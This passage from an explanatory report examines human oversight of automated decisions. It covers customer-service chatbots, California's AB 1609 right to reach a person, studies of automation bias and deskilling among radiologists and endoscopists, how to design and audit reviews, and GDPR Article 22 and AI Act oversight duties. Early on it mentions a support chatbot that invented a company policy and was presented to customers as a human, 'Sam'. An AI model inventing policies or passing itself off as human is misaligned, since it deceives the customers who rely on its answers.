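The claim about satisfaction is harder to interpret because chatbots tend to get easier questions. Suppose employees used to satisfy 95% of customers with simple questions and 80% of those with difficult ones. If a chatbot takes over the simple questions and satisfies 80% of those customers, while employees do as well as before on the difficult ones, a survey will show the same score for both, even though customers with simple questions are less satisfied than before. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna's customers had complained that answers were generic and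 that the chatbot could not handle complicated problems.

A fall in repeat issues is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the chatbot solved more problems or that more customers gave up. Moffatt asked a question, got an answer and bought a ticket, so the conversation would have looked like a success that day.

Cursor remained enthusiastic about automated support. In December 2025, Truell said that the company's internal AI help desk handled 80% of employees' requests (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). This use is less risky because employees who receive a strange answer can ask a colleague.

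All these figures come from the companies, and none is an error rate. To measure error rates, researchers could randomly assign similar questions to a chatbot or an employee, then have someone who knows the company's rules check the answers without knowing which source each came from. The chatbot might well do better on routine questions, since employees also forget rules and misread messages. An old chatbot's mistakes are also poor evidence of how often a new model would make them.

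In July 2025, three months after Cursor's chatbot invented a policy, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve event that AI customer service "does not make mistakes". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a bill, quotes Altman but says that "everybody hates" these chatbots. It cites a company's 2024 survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. The survey shows that consumers distrusted chatbots in 2024, but it doesn't show that human staff would have solved their problems better.

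### A right to reach a person

AB 1609 became law on September 28, 2026. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). They must give customers in California a simple way to ask for a human agent during business hours. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. They may not present a chatbot as human. The law will probably take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for bills signed the year before.

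Businesses fought the bill. An early version would have required a connection within five minutes, which the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called too rigid. A coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce argued in CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) that the requirements would be expensive, could make service worse and would raise prices. The requirements do add cost, because a company that must answer quickly at its busiest hour will have idle staff at other times. The final law reduces this cost by allowing appointments and excusing delays caused by emergencies.

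The law also gives companies considerable leeway. A company that adopts "commercially reasonable" standards designed to comply meets the good-faith requirement, even if some customers wait longer. Only public prosecutors can sue, and the penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, these penalties matter only if prosecutors count each affected customer as a separate violation. The law exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, where failing to reach a person could do the most harm.

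The law would have done little for Moffatt, who did speak to an employee. The 15-minute rule does not cover email, which Cursor's customers used. However, a company covered by the law would have to disclose that "Sam" was a chatbot if customers were likely to think it was a person, and that might have made them more sceptical of the answer.

The law does not require the agent to have authority to change a decision. A company could comply by connecting customers within 15 minutes to someone who can only repeat the chatbot's answer. This person would lack what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

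Attempts in the United States to create a national right to reach a person have so far failed. In August 2024 the White House said that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would start work on a rule letting customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but the bureau never proposed one, according to Elliott Advocacy. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* in July 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. Gallego's office says in a summary that the bill would require call centres to disclose the use of AI and transfer customers to a centre in the United States on request.

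In the European Union, the right to reach a human depends on the industry. According to Statement's *EU Seeks to Guarantee Consumer Rights*, an opinion piece that criticises the policy, new rules guarantee access to a human for people who buy financial products or contact a financial institution's customer service. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, explains that a chatbot cannot be a company's only contact channel, but that consumers using one have no general right to demand a human. In October 2025, two Dutch regulators took the stricter position that companies using chatbots must always let customers speak to a real employee, according to DutchNews' *Chatbots can't replace human customer service staff* (2025).

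On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The ban might cover a chatbot designed to keep customers from finding the button for a human agent. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after the act enters into force.

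## Why human reviewers miss errors, and what helps them catch them

A law can give customers the right to reach a person, or require a doctor to sign a denial, but the reviewer still has to notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have measured several reasons why reviewers often miss errors, but there is less evidence on what helps them catch more.

### Automation bias

Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake, according to a standard definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software. In an omission error, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it. In a commission error, the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation.

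In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how far wrong suggestions mislead radiologists. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms. Each came with a rating, supposedly from an AI system, on a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

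| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

By the earlier formula, very experienced radiologists who behaved like this would improve on the software's ratings only if more than about 28% of those ratings were wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is about 51%. A rating that is one step off may not change a patient's treatment, so these figures do not show that radiologists make real diagnoses worse. All the radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so part of the gap between the columns probably comes from correct suggestions helping them.

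An experiment on knee injuries had a much better result. Researchers in Beijing had 40 clinicians read 200 MRI scans for a torn ligament twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. With the AI, the clinicians made 290 errors in 8,000 readings. In 132 of those errors (45.5%, the study's best-known figure), the AI was wrong and the same clinician had been right without it. The researchers attributed these 132 errors to automation bias.

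However, the AI also helped clinicians correct 833 errors, more than six times as many as it seems to have caused. Clinicians were wrong in 12.8% of readings without the AI and 3.6% with it, while the AI alone was wrong in about 9%. Clinicians using the AI were therefore more accurate than either alone, unlike most of the human-AI combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed.

The 45.5% figure probably also overstates automation bias. In roughly 65 readings, clinicians were wrong without the AI but right with it, even though its diagnosis was wrong. They were evidently inconsistent on these difficult scans, so some of the 132 changes for the worse would have happened without the AI. Still, the AI certainly misled some clinicians without their knowing it. The researchers interviewed 20 of them, and all denied that the AI had misled them.

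*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from an online marketplace for small tasks, who had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was weaker or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, but Dratsch's radiologists show that expertise does not fully protect against the bias.

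### Ignoring good advice

People can also follow software too little. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* that this is the larger problem in their field.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a mixture of the two in hiring and lending. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

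About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI just as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

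But neither AI had much influence on individual choices. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Their choices also reflected their own preferences among applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The advice still turned a preference for women into one for men.

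### Rare errors and short checks

A reviewer who checks 30 cases a day will see about three errors a day if the software is wrong 10% of the time, but only about one every seven working weeks if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. It is hard to keep looking carefully when almost every earlier check has found no error.

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found a similar effect in 2005 when they asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Experiments on automation bias seldom test reviewers on errors this rare. In the mammogram and knee scan experiments, the suggestions were wrong for 30% and about 9% of the scans, so people reviewing a more accurate system may miss a larger share of errors than those experiments suggest.

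Passive work may also make reviewers miss errors. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, warns of "operator's dropout", in which staff who no longer have to take an active part rely too much on the software and let more errors through. It does not measure how often this happens.

Too little time per case can make a reviewer rely on the software's answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide.

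A fast check can still be a good one. In the knee experiment, doctors who did not specialise in sports injuries took an average of 16 seconds per scan without the AI and 9 seconds with it, yet their accuracy rose from 79% to 95.5%. They could see everything they needed on the screen. But someone who needs 12 minutes to find the right manager at a bakery cannot do it in three, however alert they are, and can only reread the file.

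### The cost of disagreeing

Reviewers usually have to do more work to reject an output than to accept it. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work in an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the discussion of automation bias in *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, and four of the last seven were wrong. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one.

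Reviewers who had to type the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also changed fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66%). In signal detection terms, the extra work made them demand more evidence before they disagreed. A manager who counted only corrections would have thought they were doing worse.

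With more accurate software, the fall in needless changes would matter more, so requiring reviewers to supply the right answer might reduce the total number of errors. It would still be a bad rule if a missed error could lead to someone losing their home and a needless change did little harm.

Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a chance at a bonus of £0.75, for the most accurate 10%. This did not improve accuracy. The bonus may have been too small, or participants may have lacked knowledge that a bonus could not give them, rather than effort. They caught 82% of the errors that involved a misspelled or invented number, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for which emissions count.

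People who disliked AI were more accurate in this experiment because they missed fewer errors. This is weak evidence for hiring sceptics because most of the last seven suggestions were wrong. Sceptics also changed more correct figures, which would do more harm if the software were usually right.

Reviewers may also face social consequences for disagreeing with an AI. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes AI professor Allan Tucker, who suggested that a doctor might find it less risky to agree with an AI than to overrule it and have to defend that decision if something goes wrong.

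Suppose a reviewer at Anna's benefits agency expects five times as much trouble for overruling a correct recommendation as for approving a wrong one, because the software shares the blame for a wrong approval. A reviewer who cared only about avoiding trouble would overrule the software only when more than 83% sure that it was wrong. If a wrongful refusal does far more harm than an undeserved payment, the agency should want the reviewer to overrule refusals on much weaker evidence. It could fix the reviewer's incentive by promising not to punish overrides that were reasonable at the time.

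### Loss of skill through disuse

A reviewer who relies on software for long enough may lose the ability to do the task without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that began using AI to find growths in late 2021. The centres used the software on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI before and after its introduction.

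Before they began using the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After that, on days without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience.

But the researchers did not randomly assign the periods, and other things changed between them. In comments republished by Science Media Centre Spain, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months. They might instead have changed their habits, for example by looking less carefully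 because they were used to the software marking growths.

A newer study found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, in three phases. This is how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before the software | While using it | After its removal |
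|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first.

For experienced doctors, the Norwegian study was large enough to rule out a loss as big as the Polish estimate, a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, but not a smaller one. Its confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12% rise. The studies also measured different things, and some of the adenomas that the Polish doctors missed may have been too small to count in Norway. The Polish doctors kept alternating between days with and without the software, which may have encouraged them to depend on it.

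There is some evidence that trainees benefit from training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) compared six doctors, a very small sample, and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies.

The position paper *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* recommends regular practice with the AI switched off. This seems sensible for rare emergencies in which the software might fail, but the colonoscopy studies do not show whether such practice works. They also do not show what happens to doctors who use AI for ten years, or whether doctors who lose skill become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

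### Judging first and hiding weak answers

Many proposed remedies have little evidence behind them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* examined earlier reviews of the subject and found that they mostly recommended remedies without assessing whether those remedies worked, though individual experiments have tested some of them.

One way to help reviewers catch errors is to have them judge the case before they see the software's answer. Face-matching experiments support this, because people's judgements shifted towards a computer's decision when they knew it. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including asking them to decide first. These reduced over-reliance compared with only showing an explanation, but participants liked them less.

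Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer also makes automation bias measurable. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), participants assessed tissue slides alone and then with an AI. The researchers counted automation bias only when a participant switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong prediction. An agency could measure automation bias the same way if it recorded its reviewers' first answers.

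The drawback is that a reviewer has to do the whole task, so the agency saves little time. Doing the whole task may also make reviewers hold on to their own wrong answers, which would be harmful when the software is better than they are. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study already trusted their own information too much.

Another possibility is to hide the software's answer when it is likely to mislead. The researchers in the knee experiment calculated that withholding the AI's less certain diagnoses would have led to 41.7% fewer cases in which it turned a clinician's correct answer into a wrong one. They combined answers from the two rounds they already had, and did not test this on new readings. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a 2026 simulation, found that hiding poor predictions helps when the person is a better judge than the AI, but that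 showing every prediction works better when the AI is the better judge.

Dratsch has suggested showing users how probable each output is and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The clinicians in the knee experiment saw the AI's confidence, looked at examples of its mistakes and were warned not to rely on it completely, but some were still misled. These precautions may help explain why the clinicians did so well with the AI, but the researchers did not compare them with clinicians who had no such warning.

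### Explanations

Experiments give limited support to the idea that people catch more errors when software explains its reasons. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice but no more accurate, which suggests they also accepted more wrong advice. In the other, by Zhang and colleagues, explanations had no significant effect on trust and could make decisions less accurate.

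Explanations also failed to protect doctors from a deliberately biased system. In a study covering hospitals in 13 American states, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians nine written cases of seriously ill hospital patients, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that biased predictions made the clinicians less accurate and that explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. Practice may not help much either. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they received an explanation of the algorithm and used it for several rounds.

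Daish and colleagues had a more positive result with a different kind of explanation, a chart that showed how biased the AI supposedly was. They asked 48 people without legal expertise to make parole decisions, sometimes with the chart. With it, participants showed less bias by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone, and were slightly fairer than when they had the AI's recommendations without the chart. But the researchers generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment shows that such a warning can change people's behaviour but doesn't show that it helps them recognise a biased system.

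An explanation is probably most useful when it shows reviewers what to check. If the software shows that the bakery's wages raised Anna's score, her reviewer knows to call the bakery. But if the reviewer has no time to call, the explanation may just make the flag more convincing.

### Planted errors and second readers

AESIA suggests running the forced-error test in a test environment, but an agency can also mix cases with known errors into the normal workload. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and telling the screener afterwards. The agency can use planted errors to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, and they may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. The agency has to remove the planted cases before anyone acts on the results.

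Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief that people should monitor AI only in uses where human monitoring is proven to prevent harm. One way to check is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch, but the test needs a fair number of errors. If a team catches 60 of 100, its true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If one reviewer catches 6 of 10, the range is about 26% to 88%, which is too wide to judge that person's work.

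The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Beck's participants would have done very well on a test of misspelled numbers and poorly on one about the emissions rules. To test for mistakes like the one in Anna's case, the agency would have to put another person's wages into a test file. Planting a wrong score in a file with correct wages would test for a different kind of mistake.

A second reviewer can help or harm, depending on who has the final say. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly changes 2% of right ones, as in the earlier example, and they judge independently. The share of decisions that are wrong after review is then:

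| System's error rate | One reviewer | Two reviewers, either can change the output | Two reviewers, both must agree to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 9.6% | 6.4% | 12.8% |

With accurate software, it is better to require two people to agree before they overrule it. With poor software, either should be able to.

Real reviewers are less independent than this, particularly if both see the software's answer first. Beck and colleagues warn that when people have seen the same suggestion, their agreement can make their work look better than it is. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's decision or, ideally, the software's.

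### How many reviewers a check needs

Suppose software flags 1,200 benefit claims every working day, and a proper check, including a call to an employer, takes 12 minutes. A reviewer who can spend six hours a day on checks can handle 30 claims, so the agency needs 40 reviewers. If staff are away 15% of the time, it has to employ about 47.

Now suppose only 10 reviewers are available. They have 3,600 minutes a day, or three minutes per case. Assume that 10% of the flags are wrong, that a full check catches 70% of these and a three-minute one catches 20%, and that both wrongly clear 1% of the claims that the software flagged correctly. The agency's choices are:

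| Arrangement | Wrong flags corrected | Right flags wrongly cleared | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Ten reviewers, three minutes on every case | 24 | 11 | 107 |
| Ten reviewers, full check of 300 random cases | 21 | 3 | 102 |
| Ten reviewers, full check of the 300 most doubtful cases | 56 | 2 | 66 |
| Forty reviewers, full check of every case | 84 | 11 | 47 |

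The fourth row assumes that the 300 most doubtful cases contain 80 of the 120 errors. To achieve this, the agency would need a way to tell which flags were doubtful. A low confidence score might help identify some errors, but not ones like the error in Anna's file.

If nobody checks the other 900 cases, those decisions are fully automated. If the agency instead holds those cases for a reviewer, the backlog will reach 18,000 after 20 working days. The ten reviewers would need another 60 working days to clear it, even if no new cases arrived. An agency short of staff therefore has to choose between quick checks, unchecked decisions and delay. HMRC faced this kind of choice when the experienced staff for its payroll check were not available.

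It could also raise the threshold at which the software flags a claim, so that reviewers have fewer flags to check. It would miss more fraud, but innocent people would be less likely to lose their money.

Protected time means that managers give reviewers the full 12 minutes even when more cases arrive. The arithmetic shows why this matters, but protected time does not guarantee careful work. Beck's participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones, and time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, people who spent longer were somewhat more accurate, though the extra time may not have been the cause. A timer that stops staff from approving a case too soon may therefore achieve little if they have nothing useful to do while they wait.

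### Authority to stop or change a decision

The cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School shows that reviewers need authority as well as time. But authority alone is not enough. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment were completely free to reject the AI's advice, and used that freedom partly to follow their own preferences.

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 participants after the experiment. These participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and wanted more guidance on when to override an AI. They also wanted to know how their decisions had turned out, because otherwise they could not tell whether they or the AI had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends setting clear guidelines on overrides and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible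 biases. The experiment did not test whether either would help.

### What override rates can and cannot show

The easiest measure of review is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. In the earlier notation, where e is the system's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false-overturn rate:

override rate = ec + (1 − e)f

Many values of c and f produce the same override rate. Suppose software is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases, and reviewers change 400 outputs, or 4%. A good team might correct 300 wrong outputs and spoil 100 right ones, which would leave 300 wrong decisions, 40% fewer than the software made alone. A team that chose its 400 cases at random would have the same override rate, but it would correct about 20 wrong outputs and spoil 380 right ones, which would leave 860 wrong decisions, 72% more than the software made alone.

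A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. In the second year, the radiologists rejected fewer of the lung clots the software flagged, but the software may also have improved.

Override rates are more useful when the agency knows how often the software is wrong, because the catch rate cannot be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If the software is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers change only 1% of its outputs, they catch at most 20% of its errors, even if every change they make is right.

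Comparing reviewers can also help if the agency assigns cases at random. If one reviewer changes 1% of outputs and another changes 12%, similar claimants are getting different results depending on who reads their files. The agency can use the comparison to choose which reviewers' decisions to examine, though it does not show which reviewer is better.

To estimate the catch rate, the agency has to re-examine approved cases as well as overrides. Suppose reviewers change 40 of 1,000 outputs in a week, and auditors find that 30 of the changes were right. The auditors then check a random 100 of the 960 approved outputs and find 5 wrong, which suggests about 48 errors in all 960. Reviewers therefore caught about 30 of 78 errors, or 38%. The sample is small, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 22% to 65%, and the agency should combine several weeks' samples before drawing conclusions.

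The auditors also need evidence from outside the file, or they will count the refusal of Anna's claim as a correct decision.

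## What the law requires, and whether the requirement works

Anna's benefits agency could have good reasons, and sometimes a legal duty, to keep a person involved even if it measured its reviewers' work and found that its software made fewer mistakes without them.

### Reasons other than accuracy

Anna may know something that nobody recorded, such as that another woman shares her name. An official who listens to her can act on this, while a scoring model can use only the kinds of information its designers planned for. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes a dilemma for officials such as judges and social workers, who must apply the same rules to everyone but also respond to each person's circumstances. Software is better suited to applying the same rules to everyone. But a modern language model could also read Anna's explanation,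 so being heard may not always require a human.

She also needs to be able to contest the decision, which requires notice of it, reasons she can understand, and somebody with authority to change it.

Some people object to being judged by a machine, however accurate it is. Green cites studies in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. These attitudes may change as people get used to the software, and a human official who treats people with contempt does not protect their dignity either.

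Finally, a manager, a court or Anna herself can ask a named official to explain the decision. This helps only if the official had their own reasons for it. An official who confirmed 200 flags in a shift may be able to say only that the software raised them.

The appeals officer who takes Anna's call and telephones the bakery serves all of these purposes, while a reviewer who silently approves the refusal of her claim does very little for any of them. These reasons therefore support a right to reach a capable person more strongly than they support requiring a person to sign off on every decision.

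### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

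Article 22 does not specify how much a person has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked to see her data and to have some allegedly incorrect entries erased. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

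According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to OQ because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the method because it did not know it.

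A bank therefore cannot exempt the score from Article 22 just by having an employee sign each refusal. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. It left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception. Any such law must require measures to correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. Those measures would help Anna more than a second review of the same file.

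The judgment is less clear about an agency that both calculates a score and decides the case, because the court was partly concerned about the gap that arises when one company calculates the score and another decides. The court also did not define "strongly". Even a very high rate of agreement with the score would not settle the question, because it could come from careful reviewers checking an accurate score.

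### The Uber drivers

Dutch judges looked more closely at what the reviewers had done. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, so they could no longer work through its app. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the appeal, explains that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Uber said two members of its risk team then made the final decision, and that its protocols required them to consider other facts too.

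In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had breached Article 22 in three of the four cases. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had given these drivers a chance to respond. The fourth driver had attended a personal interview before losing the account, which made it plausible that a person had really been involved. Fountain Court Chambers reports that the court thought the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act" and overturned the lower court's decision on this point.

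Uber lost because it could not show that staff involvement had made a difference. The court did not need to find that staff had never opened the files. Anna's agency would have the same difficulty if its log recorded only a name, a time and the word "confirmed". An interview is better evidence of a real review, and it can improve the decision, because a driver may explain a strange route that looks like fraud in the data. But a company could hold a five-minute interview after it had already decided.

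Uber had also refused to explain its automated decisions, citing trade secrets, but the court ruled that these did not justify a complete refusal. In a companion case about drivers' data, summarised in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court said the information must be complete enough for drivers to understand or challenge a decision.

In a newer Dutch claim, De Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human intervention. Having an employee approve every ride would be impractical, since passengers expect a car within minutes. If the claim succeeds, it would make more sense to have people examine the pay rules and hear drivers' complaints.

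Article 22 could also become weaker. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, criticises a European Commission proposal to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that member states' first draft compromise left this proposal out.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

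Article 22 concerns decisions, whereas the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the organisations that make and use them. Its strictest duties, apart from outright bans, apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing, hiring and lending. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

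- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. It may be enough for a person to supervise the system if they can follow what it is doing and intervene in time.

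The duty concerning automation bias is weaker than it may appear, because people who know about the bias can still be affected by it, as some clinicians in the knee experiment were despite a warning.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising someone's face in a crowd. Organisations may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate. These are some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

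A second check also does little good if the same resemblance fools both people. If each person independently accepts 40% of false matches, both will accept only 16%. But if innocent suspects look so much like the culprit that each person accepts 90% of the matches, both will accept at least 80%. It would help more if one of them looked for other evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time.

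### What organisations using the software must do

The AI Act defines a deployer as an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This addresses several reasons reviewers fail, but the article sets no minimum time for a check and no limit on how many cases one person may handle.

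*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that companies often point to an organisational chart to show that they have met this duty. A chart can show who is responsible for a review, but not whether that person has 12 minutes to telephone an employer.

Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents certain serious risks, and tell people when it makes or assists decisions about them. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short for some appeals. Nick van Terheyden's dispute with Cigna over a vitamin D test, for example, took seven months.

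Deployers who control the data that go into the system must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This requirement does not clearly cover a correct-looking wage record in the wrong person's file. The GDPR does, because it requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Anna's strongest legal complaint might therefore be about her data rather than the review.

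### When these duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act and has been in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is August 2, 2028, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*.

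The amendment left the wording of both articles unchanged. But according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it lets the Commission limit certain duties, including those in Article 14, for some AI in regulated products. This could matter for medical software. The Commission can limit these duties only where existing product law gives equivalent or better protection, and it must specify the details by August 2, 2027.

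Some systems in use before the new dates will not have to comply, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. It will therefore take several years to find out whether Article 14 reduces errors. Comparing old and new systems could mislead, because the newer software may simply be better.

### Britain and the American states

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Its rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

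The EU therefore prohibits these decisions, with exceptions, while Britain mostly permits them, with safeguards. British law defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so a token reviewer does not exempt a decision from the rules.

California's privacy regulator completed its regulations in September 2025, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from January 2027. That part covers technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions about things like jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. Businesses must generally let people opt out, but in many cases can instead let them appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The regulations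 do not cover government agencies, so they would not help someone in Anna's position.

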